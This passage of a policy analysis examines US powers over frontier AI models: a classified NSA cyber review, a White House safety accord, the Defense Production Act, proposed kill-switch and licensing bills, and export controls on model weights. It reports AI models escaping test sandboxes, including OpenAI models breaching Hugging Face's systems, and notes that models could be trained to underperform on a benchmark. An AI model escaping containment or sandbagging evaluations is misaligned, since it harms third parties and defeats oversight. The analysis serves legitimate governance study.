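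The two arguments are more compatible than they seem. The order is lawful because it compels nobody, and the pressure on OpenAI came mostly from a different law, which the Commerce Department had used against Anthropic. The review is therefore only as compulsory as that law allows. If a court ruled that the Commerce Department could not use export controls in this way, developers could refuse a review with much less risk. Lawmakers have proposed bills that would make review mandatory.

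The legal argument does not justify the secrecy, however. The president needed no new power to publish the framework.

### A threshold that outsiders cannot check

The government has sensible reasons to classify a cyber benchmark. Publishing detailed tests might show attackers which skills the NSA considers most dangerous, or reveal flaws in real systems. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could also train a model to do badly on them and stay under the threshold while keeping most of its ability.

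But developers cannot work out for themselves whether a model is covered. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasted this with the EU AI Act, whose criteria are public. Under the American order, a company has to ask, and officials share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a small company might never learn that its model was above the threshold.

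Congress and outside researchers are in an even weaker position. Officials can brief lawmakers in secret, but lawmakers cannot debate the threshold in an open hearing, and researchers cannot repeat the tests. Few people outside the agencies could notice if the benchmark underestimated a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if the criteria were too narrow, the review was too short or major developers declined to take part.

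The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would test. They might catch technical errors, but they would be less independent of the government than of developers because they do work for the Defense Department. The Federation also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, a step that would involve no classified tests.

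### Dangers that a cyber benchmark does not measure

A model that does poorly on the NSA's hacking tests might still help someone make a pathogen or tamper with its developer's safety research, which the tests don't cover.

Hacking ability can come from general improvements, as it did in Mythos Preview, so a cyber threshold will probably cover many of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their other dangers. It is much less likely to cover a specialized biology model, for which Biden's 2023 order had a separate threshold. Even when a model is covered, the 2026 order does not require anyone to test it for biological risk.

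Separate agreements, also voluntary, fill part of this gap. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release for cyber risks, misuse and wider national security concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements.

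### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers more kinds of risk than the June order. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official name for all AI, so the accord is not limited to superhuman systems. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

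The signatories promised four layers of oversight, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways. Several signatories had recently disclosed such incidents, including four in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission.

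The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met officials and agreed to the ones below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| Layer | Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
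| Internal safety team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | "Aim" to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company could meet every deadline in the accord without changing much, because the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work and its minimum standards are internal. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. It does cover training, which a review just before release cannot.

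The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. At its first meeting it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report could therefore address the dangers that the NSA's benchmark leaves out.

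One of its vice chairs, the defense official Emil Michael, is to build a system through which developers warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. Officials would have to rely on a contract, an export control or some other existing power to punish a company that reported late.

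## Ordering a developer to change, delay or stop

No federal statute expressly lets officials halt a training run, delay a purely domestic release or make a developer add a safeguard. The export order that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models in June 2026 concerned foreign access, and emergency economic powers also depend on a foreign interest. For a company that trains a model in the United States and sells it only to Americans, the most likely legal basis for such an order is Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct what companies produce and who gets it.

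In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic lift restrictions on its model. A safety official would usually want to impose restrictions, but would have to rely on the same few words of the statute.

### Three powers in one sentence

Section 101(a) of the DPA gives the president three powers, and each requires a different finding.

| Power | What the president must find | Example |
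|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | The contract is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense | The military's requests to a model go ahead of other customers' |
| Compelled acceptance | The same, and the company is capable of performing the contract | A developer has to take a defense contract that it had declined |
| Allocation of materials, services and facilities | The allocation is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense | A data center has to reserve chips for defense work |

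In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers only the first power well established. The government regularly uses priority orders in defense procurement, including for software. The other two powers go much further. Officials have hardly used allocation except to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic.

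The president makes the basic finding himself, so that requirement is easy to meet. A stricter test applies to controls on the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption and hardship in that market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats this test as a condition on all of Title I, but the statute applies it only to controls on general distribution. The test would probably apply to rationing AI chips nationwide, but not to an order to one developer about one model.

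Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, with the same maximum penalties as refusing to answer a DPA survey. If obeying an order makes a company break other contracts, section 707 shields it from damages.

### When a company may refuse

The Commerce Department's regulation on priority orders, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, requires companies to accept them in general. A company must turn down an order that it cannot fill by the requested date, and offer the earliest date it can manage. Having promised the capacity to an ordinary customer is no excuse. It may also refuse an order, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, if:

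- the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale or payment;
- the company does not supply the item or perform the service;
- the company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years;
- the buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item itself;
- accepting would violate another order or rule that the Commerce Department has issued under the DPA.

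The exception for a company's own use matters for upstream risk because a developer that keeps its best model in-house and has never sold access to it could refuse a priority order for that model. But the Commerce Department can override any of these grounds for refusal, and none of them applies to allocation orders, which companies generally have to obey.

### The February 2026 threat

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday or the government would invoke the DPA against the company. Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the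 new terms for unclassified work.

Hegseth did not publicly say which part of the act he meant. Rozenshtein thought it was probably Title I, and pointed out that the legal answer depended on what the Pentagon wanted. It might demand the same Claude without the contractual limits, or demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions built into the model.

#### The same model without the limits

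The government could argue that lifting the contractual limits would leave the model's weights and capabilities unchanged, so a priority order would only buy an existing service on different terms. Anthropic could reply that a buyer who rejects its usage policy is rejecting its regularly established terms of sale, which is a ground for refusing an order under the regulation. The Commerce Department could override that refusal, or the government could turn to allocation, which the president may carry out "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary.

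Anthropic also argued that the limits are part of the service. It did not sell an unrestricted version of Claude to anyone, so the Pentagon would be demanding a new product. Whether the DPA allows that is disputed. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has written that some agencies think they can force companies to accept contracts for things the companies do not ordinarily make. Baker disagrees because he thinks Congress would have had to state such a power clearly.

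Charlie Bullock, who had earlier studied the DPA's use for AI, said neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language favored the government. That may be too generous to the government, because the Commerce Department's rules reserve allocation for cases in which priority orders cannot secure enough supply for national defense, or would disrupt the economy severely and for a long time. The Pentagon already had enough access to Claude and wanted different terms of use.

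#### A retrained model

Retraining looks much more like a new product, because Anthropic would have to make a different set of weights. The government's best reply is that the DPA's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, and that Anthropic was plainly capable of the work.

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused the request and said that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. The DPA is a stronger basis because it expressly lets the government compel companies, but a court might still hesitate to make a company build something that works against its own product.

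No court had to rule on a DPA order, because the Pentagon did not issue one. When Anthropic kept its restrictions, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk instead. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because a DPA order would have treated Anthropic's technology as essential to national defense. He also thought the threat of an order might make the company give in before a judge could rule, even if the law was doubtful. Anthropic did not give in, though a smaller company might find it harder to hold out.

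### Could Title I require a safeguard?

Suppose officials learn that a new model gives useful help with a pathogen, and they want the developer to add a filter before it sells the model to American customers.

A priority order would not make a developer filter its model for every customer. The government could buy a filtered version for itself, but the developer could still sell the unfiltered one to everyone else. Officials could also compel the developer to accept a contract to build the filter, if they overcame its right to refuse orders for items it does not supply. But the developer would fulfill that contract by delivering the filter to the government alone. Officials could require the filter for every customer, but they would then be using the contract mainly to regulate the developer rather than to buy something.

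The wording of the allocation power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) is more promising. The government could let a developer use certain chips only if it installed the filter. The Commerce Department's rules also allow a "directive" requiring a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or forbidding it to use particular materials, services or facilities. Taken alone, those words would fit an order to halt a training run. Officials could also argue that keeping a powerful hacking model off the market promotes national defense, because the DPA's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure.

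The developer would answer that allocation means dividing a limited supply among users. Moving chips from a commercial training run to a missile-defense program is allocation, but idling them because the model might be dangerous is not. The rules on shortages also support the developer.

An order to withhold computing power would be easiest to defend if the military really needed the chips. If the Commerce Department reserved 50,000 of a developer's chips for defense work for 90 days, the developer's training run might slow considerably, but the developer could rent other chips and would get its own back afterward. If documents showed that officials had invented the military need to slow the run, a court might well set the order aside. Officials could likewise delay a model's release for a while by filling the developer's servers with priority work, but this would be a clumsy way to deal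 with a dangerous model, and it would stop working once the developer found more servers.

All this follows because Title I is meant to get the government more of something sooner, while a safety order usually aims to reduce or delay something.

### Limits from the courts and the Constitution

Under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear authorization from Congress when the executive branch claims a power of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein noted that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government has two decent arguments for why the doctrine should not block its use of the Defense Production Act. First, Congress wrote the act to direct private industry, so the act clearly authorizes some compulsion. Second, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, that the doctrine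 does not suit national security and foreign policy.

Whether an order raises a major question would depend largely on its scope. A 30-day restriction on one model after a serious incident might not raise one, but a standing rule that no developer may train a frontier model without permission almost certainly would. Section 101 contains nothing like a licensing system.

If Title I did not cover an order, the president would have to rely on the Constitution alone. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. In a concurring opinion that has become the usual guide to such disputes, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action,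 uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

In 1952 the DPA included a procedure for requisitioning property, and the government admitted that Truman had not met its conditions. Congress let that part of the act lapse the following year. A president who seized a data center today to stop a training run would therefore be in a worse position than Truman, with a similar claim of emergency but no requisition procedure to cite.

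Developers might also object that an order compels speech. If training decisions are editorial choices, an order to train a model to stop refusing certain requests makes the company express values it rejects. A developer that considers refusals paternalistic could likewise object to an order to add one. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic curation as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection went, and the question remains open for AI models. An order to keep a model from producing working attack code would probably be easier to defend than one about the model's opinions, because it targets what people can do with the output. An order to withhold chips would involve speech even less directly.

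### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), a bill to renew the DPA until 2031, would also narrow Title I. The president can now use Title I whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defense. Under the bill, he could use it only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster he had declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary.

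The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 on 15 April. In mid-August it still had no companion in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service. Title I and most of the rest of the existing act will expire on 11 December unless Congress acts.

These conditions would make it harder to use the DPA in a contract dispute like the one with Anthropic, because the Pentagon would have to tie its demand to an emergency. They would restrain a determined president less, because presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority, and dozens are in force. A model that had escaped its developer's control might be a convincing reason to declare another. The declaration would satisfy the new condition, but a safety order would still not be an allocation of scarce supplies.

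### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and exploited a flaw that let them into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. CFO Dive reported that Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reported that OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

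The breach is good evidence that containment failed. A test meant to measure a danger harmed another company, and one of the models was still unreleased. OpenAI had prompted the models to attempt advanced exploitation, so the breach is poor evidence that they had secret goals of their own.

No existing power would have required OpenAI to build a stronger test environment beforehand. Section 705 of the DPA would only have let officials ask how the company isolated its tests, and the June review was voluntary.

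After the breach, officials could have demanded an explanation under section 705. To suspend the unreleased model, they would have needed something like an allocation directive forbidding OpenAI to run it on particular machines. Nothing suggests that the machines were scarce or that a defense contractor needed them, so OpenAI would have had a strong case against the directive. Rules on foreign transfers would also have covered little of this activity, because an American company was using its own model on its own premises. Officials could still have asked OpenAI to stop. The company had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request a month before the breach, and afterwards it said it was strengthening containment and monitoring.

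### Bills that would supply the missing powers

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill this gap.

| Bill | What officials could do | When they could act | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a system | After a covered incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced | Suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Referred to two House committees; revision outlined in November |
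| MONITOR Act | Refuse approval for an advanced model | Before release | Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Mostly from 18 months after enactment | Discussion draft |

#### Shutdown orders after an incident

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the kill switch bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would make large AI companies keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a proportionate response. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime, and defiance could cost it $20 million a day.

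Lieu's office mentioned the Hugging Face breach when it announced the bill, but the bill might not have covered the breach. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a structured test. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, but the plainer reading would favor OpenAI. The drafters had little chance to address this, because the text is dated 13 July, eight days before the breach was disclosed.

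The bill may also miss new models, because it covers a company only if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If each model counts as a separate technology, a new one has no revenue from the previous year, and an unreleased one has no revenue at all. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also questioned whether the bill would reach the unreleased model. Homeland Security could correct this by rule, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

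For the bill to apply, the computing power used in training must also have cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its maximum speed, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the price falls to $1, the threshold doubles to 1.4 × 10^26. Larger training runs would then fall outside the bill, while better methods were making smaller runs more capable.

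The most important limit of the shutdown power for upstream risk is that officials could use it only after an incident. They could not use it to stop a training run or hold back a release because tests had revealed a danger.

#### Orders before the harm

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would fill that gap by letting the commerce secretary restrict a model during development or internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The secretary would also have to justify the order at an expedited hearing. The kill switch bill, by contrast, sets no expiry date and treats the department's silence on a company's petition as a rejection.

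The threshold for such an order is high. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Hugging Face breach would probably have counted as a loss of control, which developers would have to report. To suspend the model involved, the secretary would have had to show that it might soon do something far worse. A model's earlier escape from a test would be some evidence of that, but perhaps not enough.

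The bill would also miss many frontier models. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning, and the new Commerce Department official who would run the system could raise that threshold but not lower it. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the threshold. Even if the bill had been law, the secretary could not have suspended those models under section 8, however dangerous they turned out to be.

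Only Section 8 would let federal officials restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would settle the argument over Title I of the DPA for such cases, because a president who used the DPA instead would be acting against Congress's will, the situation in which Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest. Officials could still restrict a model on other grounds, such as foreign access.

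*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the bill went from discussion draft to introduction in seven weeks. Progress then slowed. In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The original version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas. Trahan's November outline would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

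#### Approval and inspection

Two newer proposals would give officials a regular role instead of an emergency one. In September, Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for independent monitors inside every AI company. His MONITOR Act, announced in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would make the voluntary review compulsory, but approval at release would still come too late for an accident like the Hugging Face breach.

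The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice a weak test environment before a model escaped from it. According to Transformer, it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation. But the draft had only one Republican backer in early December.

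Senate negotiators had been working on another draft in September that included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would have overridden state AI laws. That week, a coalition of consumer and AI safety groups urged senators to set binding federal standards that states could exceed instead, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

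Lieu wants the kill switch bill passed before this Congress ends in early January, when any unpassed bill will have to start again. If it fails, he will be better placed to revive it, since House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November and will control the chamber in the new Congress.

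## Licensing the transfer of closed model weights

Under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add a technology to its control list without first asking for public comments. BIS did this for model weights in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any foreign country. BIS never enforced the rule and removed it in November 2026, but it is still the most detailed American design for licensing the transfer of weights.

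### Five questions for an exporter

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) explains step by step how an exporter applies the rules. For a company that wants to send a model abroad, the steps can be reduced to five questions.

1. Is the item subject to the EAR? Nearly everything in the United States is, and so are American items anywhere in the world and some foreign-made ones. Published information is not.
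2. Which entry on the control list covers it? Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 4E091, the number BIS created for weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry goes into a leftover category called EAR99.
3. Where is it going? Each entry gives the reasons for control, and the EAR match those reasons to countries. The strictest treatment usually goes to Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran.
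4. Who will receive it, and for what use? Even an EAR99 item needs a license if it is going to certain companies on BIS's Entity List, or if the exporter knows that it will serve a foreign military intelligence agency.
5. Does a license exception apply? An exception lets the exporter go ahead without an application, on stated conditions. Without one, the exporter has to apply. BIS often announces in advance how it will treat applications, for instance with a presumption of denial, which an applicant can overcome but seldom does.

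Software can be exported by sending the code to another country or by offering it to people there for download. Remote use of software on an American server has traditionally not counted as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule kept to that tradition by controlling where the weights were stored and placing no new restrictions on foreign customers with hosted access.

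### Deemed exports and foreign direct products

Two doctrines stretch the EAR well beyond parcels and files that leave the country.

Under the EAR, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylum holder. An Indian engineer on a work visa, for example, would need to be covered by a license before seeing technology that requires one for India. Because BIS classified model weights as technology, the deemed export doctrine would have applied to foreign laboratory staff who could open the weight files. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, and BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied countries and territories.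 The exemption might not have covered short-term contractors.

The foreign direct product rules apply the EAR to things made abroad with American technology. A chip made in Taiwan with American software or equipment, for example, can be subject to the EAR. The AI Diffusion Rule extended this approach to model weights by treating a data center as a plant that produces them. If the plant's major components were controlled chips or servers, weights above the threshold were subject to the EAR. A French developer that trained a model in France on such chips could have needed American permission to send its own weights to Brazil, even after fine-tuning them on uncontrolled hardware.

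BIS reasoned that weights made abroad are as dangerous in the wrong hands as weights made in the United States. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) called the scope "breathtaking", because few closed-weight models anywhere would have fallen outside it. The firm also doubted that BIS could enforce its claim over foreign-made weights, or that foreign developers would even learn of it, let alone comply.

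### What ECCN 4E091 covered

BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Producing them takes thousands of advanced chips and months of training, while the architecture and supporting code are often public or easy to reverse-engineer.

The entry covered the weights of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Later training counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing data did not. For example, if a developer used 9.5 × 10^25 operations for the first stage of training, fine-tuning with another 6 × 10^24 would have raised the total to 1.01 × 10^26 and made the weights subject to the control.

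BIS excluded smaller models because companies already stored their weights around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. It expected the next generation, trained with more than 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The threshold looks worse since Kaplan's disclosure, because ECCN 4E091 would not have covered most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

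The entry did not cover published weights, because BIS thought that for the time being their benefits outweighed their risks. BIS also excluded closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. Anyone could download a stronger model, so requiring a license for these closed models would have burdened their developers without protecting anyone.

The exclusion would have made control over any particular model temporary. If open-weight models were nine months behind the frontier, a new closed model would have needed a license for about nine months. This suited BIS, which wanted time to understand each generation and develop safeguards before the weights spread.

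BIS's explanation compared models by how powerful they were, but the note in the control list compared them by training operations. The note excluded a closed model from control if it was trained with fewer operations than the number "needed" to train one as capable as the best open model, judged by widely used benchmarks. Developers do not all need the same number of operations to reach a given capability. If the figure was 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and a very efficient developer used 1.2 × 10^26 to build a model much better than any open one, the note, read literally, would have excluded that model too. A developer in doubt could classify its own model with the help of government guidance, or ask BIS to classify it.

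A separate allowance covered companies that started with published weights and trained them further in private. The resulting weights stayed outside the entry if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the figure for matching the best open model, whichever was higher. With that figure at 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the limit would have been 3.75 × 10^25. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards usually takes far less computing power than this generous limit allowed, so a company could have sent the altered weights abroad without a license.

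### Allies, everyone else and the guards on the door

The license requirement applied worldwide, but an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization removed it for most friendly recipients. The 19 eligible places were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

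Eligibility for the exception depended mainly on where the recipient and its ultimate parent company were headquartered. A company from a listed country could hold the weights in any country except Macau and those in Group D:5, if the building met BIS's security conditions. A company from anywhere else could not use the exception, even for a data center in London, and would have had to apply for a license under a presumption of denial.

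AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text, includes the security conditions. They were demanding:

- The data center had to meet the American government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year.
- The server area could have no windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours, or an intrusion alarm had to bring a response within 15 minutes.
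- The weights had to sit on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data.
- Operators had to vet people with unescorted access, exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country, and run a program against insider threats.

One condition limited how fast data could leave. Operators had to set a maximum rate for every interface that gave access to the weights. If that rate would let a thief extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be narrow, designed for a purpose such as answering customers' requests, and secured against extraction. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, so these stricter requirements would have applied from roughly 127 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection. A busy model produces more text than that for its customers,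 so its interface would have needed the extra protection.

The conditions were due to start in January 2026, eight months after the license requirement. It is not quite clear where they applied. The text of the exception seems to impose them on every foreign data center that holds weights, but Gibson Dunn described them as a condition for countries not on the list.

BIS also addressed a way to evade the controls by using American cloud companies. A foreign company could have its American subsidiary rent chips in Virginia, train a model and send the weights to the parent company. If the parent was from a country not on the list, BIS told cloud providers to treat this as a warning sign and ask whether the customer meant to export the weights, because a provider that helped with an unlicensed export might also be held responsible.

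### One model in Dublin and Warsaw

Suppose the rule had taken full effect. A developer in California has a closed-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and matching the best open model would take 1.5 × 10^26. The developer wants an Irish cloud company to hold a copy of the weights in Dublin and run the model for European customers. It then considers the same deal with a Polish company in Warsaw.

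| Question | Irish company, Dublin | Polish company, Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Is it subject to the EAR? | Yes, because the weights are in the United States | Yes, for the same reason |
| Which ECCN? | 4E091: unpublished, above 10^26 operations and above the figure for matching the best open model | 4E091 |
| Does the destination require a license? | Yes, like every other country | Yes |
| Is there a problem with the recipient or the use? | No, if the parent company is also from a listed country and the use is ordinary business | No specific prohibition, but the headquarters is off the list |
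| Does an exception apply? | Yes, if the data center meets the security conditions | No |
| Result | The developer can send the weights | The developer has to apply, and BIS presumes denial |

This outcome is awkward because Poland belongs to both the European Union and NATO. It also has little to do with how well either company guards its servers. The developer could have sent the weights to a German cloud company's data center in Warsaw that met the conditions. It could also have left them in Dublin and let Polish customers use the model over the internet, which required no license under the rule. But a transfer to a Dublin data center whose ultimate owner was Polish would have faced the same presumption of denial as the original transfer to Warsaw.

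If the developer only rented machines from the Polish company under the contract and still owned the weights, it could have argued that it was exporting them to itself, because the exception defined the final recipient as the owner. BIS might well have replied that the security of the weights depends on who operates the facility.

The rule would have given officials a say over transfers to Warsaw, but BIS might never have heard about a transfer to Dublin. The exception required foreign buyers of chips to provide a certificate, which the exporter had to send to BIS for large orders. It required no such report for weights, although exporters had to keep records.

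### Objections and withdrawal

Before BIS published the rule, American technology companies warned that it would disrupt and harm their business, according to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025). Foreign governments also protested. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. The Trump administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

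BIS had anticipated much of this in January. It argued that a worldwide requirement was necessary because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips, and weights are even easier to transfer. It kept the scope narrow, exempted allied companies and did not restrict hosted access, so foreign customers could still use the best models. It also argued that spreading the technology in stages would leave time to develop safeguards.

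BIS was more convincing than its critics on whether controlling weights would harm innovation. The entry covered very few models, and their developers already guard the weights closely. The rule's chip quotas, which covered most of the world, mattered much more commercially. The diplomatic objection was stronger, as the Warsaw example shows. A rule that judged the data center and gave less importance to the owner's nationality might have protected the weights equally well with less harm to alliances. But the administration withdrew the whole rule without trying to save the part on weights.

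The formal removal took another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that BIS had never enforced it. The new rule, which mainly restricts Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, did not replace ECCN 4E091. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) listed two surviving parts of the old rule: an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Gibson Dunn had predicted in January 2025 that enough of the framework would outlast the change of president for companies to start preparing, which was reasonable for chips but wrong for weights.

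The entry for model weights had meanwhile stayed in the regulations, and an exporter who read it closely could still conclude that a license was necessary. But when the Commerce Department decided in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's newest models, it based its letter on other powers.

### What still applies to weights

As of 5 December 2026, the control list has no entry for model weights. Weights exported from the United States are probably still subject to the EAR, as an EAR99 item. On that reading, the developer in California could now send its weights to Dublin or Warsaw without a license. It would need a license to send them to Cuba or North Korea, to a recipient on the Entity List whose listing covers all items, or for certain uses connected with weapons or military intelligence. An ordinary company in Shanghai with no such connections could probably receive the weights without a license,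 even though BIS strictly controls the chips used to produce them.

Even the classification of weights as technology is open to argument. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use something else, and a developer might argue that weights are the product itself, not instructions for one. Their listing in a technology entry, ECCN 4E091, had settled the question for that entry, but it no longer exists.

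BIS could restore control quickly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes three ways:

- ECRA lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- BIS can send one company an is-informed letter, which tells it that it needs a license for specified transactions. For this it can cite an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia.
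- BIS can place an item in 0Y521, a temporary category for things that need control but have no entry yet, and publish the technical limits that trigger it.

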